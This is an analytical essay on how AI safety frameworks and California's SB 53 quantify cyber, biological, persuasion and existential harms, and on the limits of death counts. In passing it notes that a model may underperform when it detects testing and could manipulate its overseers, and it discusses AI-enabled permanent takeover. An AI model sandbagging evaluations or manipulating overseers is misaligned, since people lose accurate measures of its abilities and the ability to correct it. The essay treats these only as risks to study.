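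These figures are much less certain than they look. The interval around the $500 billion estimate is so wide that the added harm could range from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion even if every other input were right. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten types to add up to $500 billion, and describe the effects of filters and vetting as illustrative guesses. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

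The success rate is uncertain too. Multiplying separate estimates for each step of a corporate attack gives 8.4% instead of 60%, which would cut the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. The $12 billion could also be too low, because it counts only new attempts. If the model also raised the success rate of the 50,000 existing attempts from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion.

Anterola and colleagues make only one strong claim, that releasing such a model to the public would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. This claim seems safe, because it would be false only if the model added less than about a seventieth of the attacks they assume. Safeguards would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year.

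They use SB 53's $1 billion as a rough reference, but the Act applies that figure to a single incident, and most of their total comes from small crimes. Only two of their ten attack types cost more than $1 billion on average per successful attack: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and compromise on a national scale, at $10 billion. Their inputs imply that the model would add about one such attack every 380 years, or about $10 million of expected harm a year. This result depends heavily on their assumption that the model gives little help to the most sophisticated attackers, and some attacks of the other types would cost far more than average. Taken at face value, though, the inputs make cyber risk huge when measured in expected dollars but tiny when measured by the chance that an incident exceeds SB 53's $1 billion.

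The dollar estimate is also little help in deciding when safeguards should start. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year by this method. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed it in two of ten runs, would add $55.9 billion. The estimates for all three models are far above $1 billion, so Anterola and colleagues base their proposed capability threshold on the test itself. Extra safeguards would start once testing reliably showed that a model could complete the whole attack at least some of the time with a fixed amount of computing. They say this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

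### Why biology gets no number

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but don't put numbers in it. Researchers can check estimates of cybercrime against breach reports and victim surveys, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has a useful record of how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people die. Experts can estimate all three carefully, but they have no data to check those estimates against.

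The available tests also cover only part of an attack. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and find that most tests measure knowledge and planning. There are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with the physical stages. Suppose better planning raises the chance of success at the first stage from 50% to 100%, while the remaining stages together have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The overall chance doubles from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, but more help with planning cannot raise it further. Anterola and colleagues warn that this limit may not last, because laboratory automation and biological design tools are starting to make the later stages easier.

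Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process. According to Anterola and colleagues, participants' laboratory protocols scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip could be due to chance. A model may also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

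Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a biological threshold would need but don't set one. Such a threshold might apply when AI at least doubles the estimated chance of a successful attack and the increase comes from the attack's physical stages. They designed it around mass-casualty attacks, so it could miss a model that makes an attack with 60 deaths more likely, even though SB 53 covers such attacks.

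A missing estimate can distort a ranking as badly as a wrong one. A board that saw $67.9 billion beside cyber and a blank beside biology might fund cyber first only because cyber had a number. It would do better to ask how likely a biological attack would have to be to match the cyber figure. At $14.2 million a death, $67.9 billion equals about 4,800 deaths a year. An attack that kills 100,000 people would match that if it had a 4.8% chance of happening each year, and a pandemic that kills 10 million would need a yearly chance of about 0.05%. Many experts could say whether they think the real chances are above or below those figures, even if they couldn't defend a precise estimate.

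Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI didn't wait for a number before setting capability thresholds for models that could help people with limited skills or resources make biological weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its threshold despite lacking "definitive evidence". Fear of the worst case seems to explain these decisions better than the quality of the data does.

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the pace of progress rather than a unit of harm. A company would reach it if a model made AI improve at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with a capabilities index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points in the 134 days up to the announcement of Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of about 16 points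 a year. That is 2.7 times faster, so Mythos did not reach the threshold.

### What companies and regulators added and dropped

OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, which was one of four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. The others were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The highest level of persuasion risk described a model able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests, but did not specify a number of victims.

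OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. It said the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as ways to verify where online content came from. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

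Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that the change was a move away from treating persuasion as a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive" and replied that the need for a response from society doesn't excuse OpenAI from making its own. When he asked OpenAI's model o3 to evaluate the argument, it recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

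Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It is concerned that people could cause severe harm by misusing a model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company said the change built on its research into how generative AI can manipulate people. The European Union's Code of Practice also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, because it could endanger democratic processes and fundamental rights.

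This pattern fits the idea that units matter. OpenAI defines severe harm by casualties and economic damage, and it left persuasion out. Google DeepMind and the EU both included persuasion. Google DeepMind gives no figure for severe harm, and the EU's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights and society as a whole. But these are only three cases, and the organisations differ in many other ways. In 2024, Anthropic gave a different reason for leaving persuasion out of its commitments, saying it did not understand the capability well enough.

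Anthropic's treatment of cyber risk doesn't fit well with the idea that the unit affects which risks are tested first. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy described dangerous cyber abilities but said that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues say it did so without settling the question, and they report no further reason. The lack of a unit can hardly explain the decision, because cyber damage is the easiest of these harms to express in dollars.

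In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having High cyber capability and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated corporate attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic still tested the model's cyber abilities, which shows that a company can test for a risk without committing in advance to a response.

### Persuasion measured in points

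Researchers can measure persuasion well without a casualty unit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compares AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with an AI model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

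| Human persuaders | Shift in attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for their preparation time and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but did not significantly improve their results.

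Speed and volume seem to explain much of the AI's lead. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling when their partner was making things up.

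In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When participants were surveyed again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger, which few voters would do. The study is strong evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people in text, but much weaker evidence that it can change an election.

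A points scale can't be converted directly into votes, but researchers could estimate votes with the same kind of formula that Anterola and colleagues use for cyberattacks. Suppose a campaign holds 2 million conversations, and 1% of them switch a person's vote and the effect lasts until election day. Those 20,000 switched votes could reverse a result decided by fewer than 40,000, because each one subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds a vote to the other. A company could use such an estimate to compare two models or two safeguards, but not to weigh votes against deaths.

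Persuasion ranks low partly because of how people divide harms into domains. Persuasion used for theft already has a dollar value, but it is counted as cyber risk. Anterola and colleagues estimate that phishing accounts for $19.2 billion of the cyber harm that Mythos Preview would add, and that fraudulent business emails and similar tricks account for $15 billion, which together make up half of the cyber total. That total includes the harm when a model persuades an accountant to send money to a criminal, but not when it persuades a voter to believe a lie.

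### Does the unit decide what companies test?

OpenAI's explanation for dropping persuasion is the most direct evidence that units influence priorities, but the timing suggests that the unit wasn't enough on its own to cause the change. OpenAI had already tracked persuasion for 16 months under a definition of severe harm that referred to deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 can't have been the cause, because it became law five months after the change.

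OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, which doesn't directly kill anyone or destroy property, out of concern that faster progress could create new dangers before people can control them. Persuasion could also lead to severe harm indirectly, for example if a model manipulated the people overseeing it. OpenAI could reply that most political persuasion works slowly and leaves society time to respond, whereas runaway self-improvement might not. That would be a reason to treat the two risks differently, but it depends on speed and reversibility, not on whether anyone can count the victims.

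Changing the casualty and damage figures also seems to have had little effect, since OpenAI kept much of the wording of its capability thresholds when it adopted lower figures for SB 53. The kind of harm that counts might matter more.

Ease of measurement only partly explains the order in which risks are tested. If it were the only factor, biology would come well behind cyber, and persuasion would have become more attractive to test as the experiments improved. Cost and time probably matter too. A company can run a simulated cyberattack ten times without recruiting anyone, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues needed nearly 7,000 participants and almost seven months. A team that wants results for every new model will favour the cheaper, faster test.

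A team should also consider how much its work would reduce each risk. In the invented ranking, cyber has a slightly higher expected loss than biology. But if $5 million of testing would cut either the biological risk by 2% or the cyber risk by 1%, the biological tests would prevent about $28 million of expected loss and the cyber tests about $15 million. The team should then test biology first.

Secrecy affects what companies test and what outsiders can see. Classified information is one reason OpenAI doesn't fully track nuclear threats. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow most of the persuasion transcripts to be shared, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models. A public list of tests may therefore leave out a risk that a company or government examines closely in private.

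Incidents can change priorities quickly, even when nobody is hurt. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical cyber threshold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and tightened its monitoring, and that much of the framework it was rewriting dated from 2023. Public concern is a less reliable guide to which risks get priority. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed worried about disinformation and surveillance almost as often as about weapons, but that concern hasn't produced similar thresholds.

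Companies may also keep testing the risks on earlier lists. Stelling and colleagues found that safety frameworks tend to focus on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A risk missing from the first lists could stay off them for years without anyone deciding that it matters less.

A legal threshold can leave the order of testing to developers. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't tell them which to test first or forbid them to test for manipulation. It probably affects the order indirectly, by taking up testers' time. If a team has ten testers and the legally required work takes eight of them, only two are left for everything else. A company can avoid this problem by hiring more testers.

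Each explanation predicts something different:

| If testing depends mainly on | then it should change when |
|---|---|
| the unit of harm | a law or company starts to count votes or violated rights |
| ease of measurement | researchers develop a better test, whatever the law counts |
| cost | the same test becomes cheaper |
| secrecy | outside evaluators get access to restricted information |
| public concern | an incident makes the news |
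| earlier lists | a new company chooses its categories from scratch |

The EU Code offers a partial test because signatories must assess manipulation, while companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, need not follow it. If signatories began to test for manipulation much more than comparable companies outside the Code, the rule would be a likely cause. But companies that already cared about manipulation may have been more willing to sign, so researchers would need to compare each company's tests before and after the Code.

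An experiment could better isolate the unit's effect. Researchers could give safety staff the same descriptions of threats, randomly vary whether the harm is stated in deaths, dollars, votes or without a number, and ask them to divide 100 days of testing among the threats. If stating the harm in votes moved 20 days to persuasion, cost and secrecy couldn't explain the shift. The unit might affect real budgets less than answers on a questionnaire, so the researchers would also need staffing records from before and after January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

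## Can a death count separate a disaster from an existential catastrophe?

A plane crash that kills 80 people and a pandemic that kills all eight billion people alive both exceed the casualty threshold in California's SB 53. The pandemic is 100 million times as deadly, but the law has no higher category for it. Raising the threshold to OpenAI's "thousands" would exclude the crash but still put 2,000 deaths in the same category as eight billion.

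A legislature could add tiers, such as a second category starting at 50,000 deaths and a third at 50 million, each with stricter duties. Sixty deaths can strain one city's hospitals, 60,000 would call for a national response, and 60 million would require governments to act together. A developer would only have to estimate a death toll to within a factor of about a thousand, which may be as close as anyone can get for an engineered pathogen.

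A logarithmic scale, like the one on an F-N curve, separates these events in tenfold steps without any cutoffs:

| Event | Deaths | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | 80 | 1.903 |
| Severe pandemic | 50 million | 7.699 |
| War that kills 99% of people | 7.92 billion | 9.899 |
| Human extinction | 8 billion | 9.903 |
| Permanent world dictatorship, established without violence | 0 | none |

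The scale works well for the first two events but not for the others. The war and extinction are only 0.004 steps apart, although 80 million people would survive the war. The dictatorship has no position on the scale because its death count is zero, and zero has no logarithm. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so both extinction and the dictatorship could qualify.

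### Where does a global catastrophe begin?

Researchers who study the largest disasters have proposed a category below existential catastrophe, called global catastrophe, but they don't agree on where it starts. The Future of Humanity Institute's web page for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, excludes an event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage and includes one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion. The editors saw no need to set an exact cutoff between them. Both pairs imply $1 million per death, a twentieth of SB 53's implied rate. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, treated the higher pair as the threshold. On his reading, a pandemic that killed three million people would not qualify, whereas the editors left that open.

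*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or 800 million people today, and humanity can still recover. One of its examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. That was well below 10% of the population at the time, so "affected" must include people who fell ill and survived. The paper defines existential risks without a numerical threshold, as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

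The US Congress defined global catastrophic and existential risks without numbers in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act's definitions, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, describe a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". They limit existential risk to human extinction, so a permanent world dictatorship could be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The vague wording does little harm because the Act tells federal officials to assess these risks and report every ten years, and doesn't require companies to decide whether a model exceeds a limit. Pielke (2024) reported in *Global Existential Risks* on 13 November 2024 that the Department of Homeland Security had published the first assessment about two weeks earlier.

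### Why extinction might be a different kind of loss

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the first war or the one between the two wars. At today's population, the first difference is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million. Parfit expected most people to choose the first. He thought the second was "very much greater", because only the second war would end human history. Civilization is a few thousand years old, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years.

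Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimated this loss. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, they would live 10¹⁸ years in total, or 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. Eight billion deaths would be less than a millionth of those lives. Bostrom considers the estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

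Bostrom judges a risk by its scope, severity and probability. Scope runs from one person to nearly all future generations, and severity runs from barely noticeable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. An existential risk is at the top of both scales. A death count measures part of a disaster's severity and scope, but only for people alive at the time.

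Many existential catastrophes would leave people alive. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the examples of a ruined environment that reduces people to foraging forever and a totalitarian regime that enslaves the world.

A death count can't separate a disaster from an existential catastrophe, however high the threshold. Suppose a ruler used AI surveillance and automated police to take over every government, killed 40 people in the process, and could never be removed. The takeover would fall below SB 53's casualty threshold but would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would exceed that threshold a million times over, yet humanity has recovered from a comparable one.

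### What people say about Parfit's comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced his first war with an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80% of people, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. The table gives the share of this group who chose the second. Some participants saw altered versions of the question.

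| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
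| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long, happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 participants, divided among the versions. Parfit was right about the public, since only about a fifth thought losing the last 20% was worse than losing the first 80%. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long term. The sterilization result supports this less well in America, where the rise from 19% to 29% was not statistically significant.

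A reminder more than doubled the share in both countries, so many participants probably had not thought about the distant future. But the reminder also drew their attention to one consideration, and a reminder that described the victims might have moved them the other way. The happy-future version went further by guaranteeing that humanity would recover after the smaller catastrophe. These results show that people's answers depend on what they expect to happen afterwards, but they don't establish which answer is right.

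People also respond weakly to large numbers in general, which the psychologist Paul Slovic calls psychic numbing. In a 1997 study he wrote with David Fetherstonhaugh and others, participants valued saving 4,500 refugees more highly in a camp of 11,000 people than in a camp of 250,000. Participants also said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 when it threatened 290,000.

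A logarithmic scale is similarly insensitive to additional deaths when the toll is already high. A rise from 10 deaths to 20 moves an event as far up the scale as a rise from four billion to eight billion. The scale is useful for fitting very different events on one graph, but a company that divided its safety budget in proportion to scores on it would spend far too little on the largest disasters.

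Comparisons with smaller disasters may not change people's priorities. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's top priority. Half first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. That comparison lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't significantly change how participants ranked extinction against health care, education and other current issues.

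In another survey by Coleman and colleagues, 251 Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues, behind homelessness and just behind law and order. The median participant put the chance of extinction within 100 years at about 5%, so the low ranking wasn't due to a belief that extinction was impossible. Participants may care more about people alive now than about future generations, but the researchers say they did not examine this rigorously.

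### Should future people count?

Some philosophers would defend the public's answer to Parfit. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who never exist don't miss the lives they would have had, so extinction harms only those who die or suffer from it. On the strictest version, the war that kills everyone is worse than the war that kills 99% mainly because it kills another 80 million people, so a death count measures both wars fairly well.

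Bostrom's figure depends on the opposite assumption, that a future person's life is worth as much as a present person's, even if the future person might never exist. The public seems unsure about this. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that people who give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness may not consider extinction bad. They are still likely to see a permanent totalitarian regime as a catastrophe, because its victims would exist and suffer. Such a regime is therefore a stronger example than extinction of why death counts are inadequate, since the argument doesn't depend on valuing lives that never begin.

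A separate objection is that even if future people matter, there may not be so many of them. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that a high risk of extinction in every century makes a long future unlikely. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average. If people eliminated this century's risk, the average would rise to five. With a risk of 0.1% per century, eliminating this century's risk would also add one century, raising the average from 999 to 1,000.

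At eight billion lives per century, four centuries would contain 32 billion lives. Extinction would then prevent four times as many lives as it ended, compared with more than a million times as many on Bostrom's estimate. Humanity can expect to last a billion years only if the risk falls to about one in 10 million per century and stays there. Ord expects a large fall because he thinks humanity is passing through its most dangerous period. Thorstad thinks the arguments for such a steep and lasting fall are weak. If he is right, Parfit's second difference may still be larger than the first, but not overwhelmingly so.

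The size of Bostrom's estimate also creates a practical problem. Suppose a safety team can either prevent a pathogen release that would certainly kill 60 people or reduce the chance of extinction by one in 100 trillion. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the second choice saves 100 lives on average, so it takes priority. No test could confirm such a small reduction, or even rule out that the team's work had slightly increased the risk. The same reasoning would let the team use a guess to justify neglecting every other harm, including discrimination and surveillance.

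Bostrom proposes maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he calls this a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral goals. A company could also prevent the problem by reserving a fixed share of its testing, perhaps 30 days in every 100, for irreversible outcomes. The share would be arbitrary, but outsiders could see it and argue about it much more easily than a probability of one in 100 trillion.

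*Democratising Risk* objects that the moral assumptions behind much research on existential risk don't represent what most people want, and that vague definitions often hide those assumptions. It recommends studying catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of whether humanity should continue, and using democratic deliberation. Under this approach, a regulator could require precautions against irreversible outcomes without deciding how many unborn people to count.

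### Catastrophes without a single incident

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagrees with Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event" and argues that smaller harms can also accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. People usually classify these harms as ethical or social risks rather than existential ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how repeated disruptions could build up, weakening a society's ability to cope until one further event triggers a catastrophe.

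Suppose an attack on a power grid kills 300 people in a country with sound banks and trusted officials. Ten years later, automated fraud has ruined many of the banks, and people have seen so many fake emergency warnings that they ignore real ones. A second, identical attack then leads to famine and the fall of the government. An investigator could attribute all the deaths to the second attack, although the fraud and the fake warnings did much to make it so deadly. Each of those earlier harms could have stayed below a casualty threshold, and SB 53's single-incident rule prevents adding them together.

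*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over economies, governments and cultures without an attack, hostile AI or any single transformative advance. All three have served people partly because they depended on people's work, taxes and participation, which AI could increasingly replace. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a version in which people lose their jobs to AI and eventually can't afford basic necessities. Many might die, but their deaths couldn't be traced to a particular incident.

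One reply is that slow harms matter because they make a decisive event more likely. Ord calls such harms risk factors. He told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers might remove a tenth of this century's existential risk, and he listed mass unemployment caused by AI as another possible factor. On this view, a regulator can still define catastrophe by the decisive event if it also monitors risk factors. But that definition doesn't work for Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which may have no decisive event.

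Another reply, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticises the mechanism by which a gradual decline would become permanent in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. Under mass unemployment, for example, people who lose their jobs can still vote, strike while some jobs remain, or elect a government that taxes AI companies and shares the revenue. The decline becomes existential only if all such remedies fail permanently.

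Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of influence in one area make losses in others more likely. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to workers, and companies with more economic power can influence both politics and culture. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish that people would fail to notice or to act in time, and Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data. A regulator could start by tracking the share of national income that goes to wages, or how often officials overrule an automated decision. These figures could reveal a loss of influence years before any deaths, although a fall in wages alone would not show that the loss was permanent.

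### What a test of recovery would have to specify

A death count works well for disasters from which people can recover, because it measures their scale and helps governments decide how much help to send. A law would need a second criterion to identify an existential catastrophe, and the obvious one is whether recovery is possible. That criterion would be hard to apply unless the law also specified what has to recover and by when.

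After Parfit's hypothetical war, which kills 99% of people, the population would have to grow a hundredfold to return to its earlier size. That would take about 460 years at 1% annual growth or 230 years at 2%, so the war would fail a test that allowed 200 years for recovery but pass one that allowed 1,000. Population may also be the wrong thing to measure, because both tests would pass a world of eight billion people under a permanent dictatorship and fail a free and prosperous world of one billion.

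Greaves also considers definitions based on value instead. Under one of them, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected future value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. She suggests that either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable fraction. Suppose a world dictatorship has a 60% chance of being permanent, in which case it would destroy 90% of the future's value, and that the lasting loss would be negligible if it fell. The expected loss is 0.6 × 90% = 54%, so the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50% cutoff but not at the 90% cutoff.

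The 60% also depends on whose evidence is used. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and the public still hopes to overthrow it. The rulers estimate the loss at 90%, but if ordinary citizens see a 5% chance that the regime is permanent, they estimate it at 4.5%. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, not when people learned that it was permanent. She considers defining existential catastrophe by objective chances, which would place it at the takeover, but a regulator would still have to rely on the evidence it had.

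A law that waited for proof that a loss was permanent would take effect too late, because nobody can be sure of that while there is still time to recover. People can't learn the odds from experience either. Ord told Fitch that it might take a thousand trials to measure a 1% chance with any confidence, and humanity can't survive even one failed trial. A law would therefore have to state a probability as well as a period. For example, it might require a developer to act if independent assessors see at least a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model could cause a worldwide loss of self-government that people could not reverse within 100 years. The assessors would disagree about the probability, but they would have to consider a takeover that kills nobody, which they could ignore under a casualty threshold.
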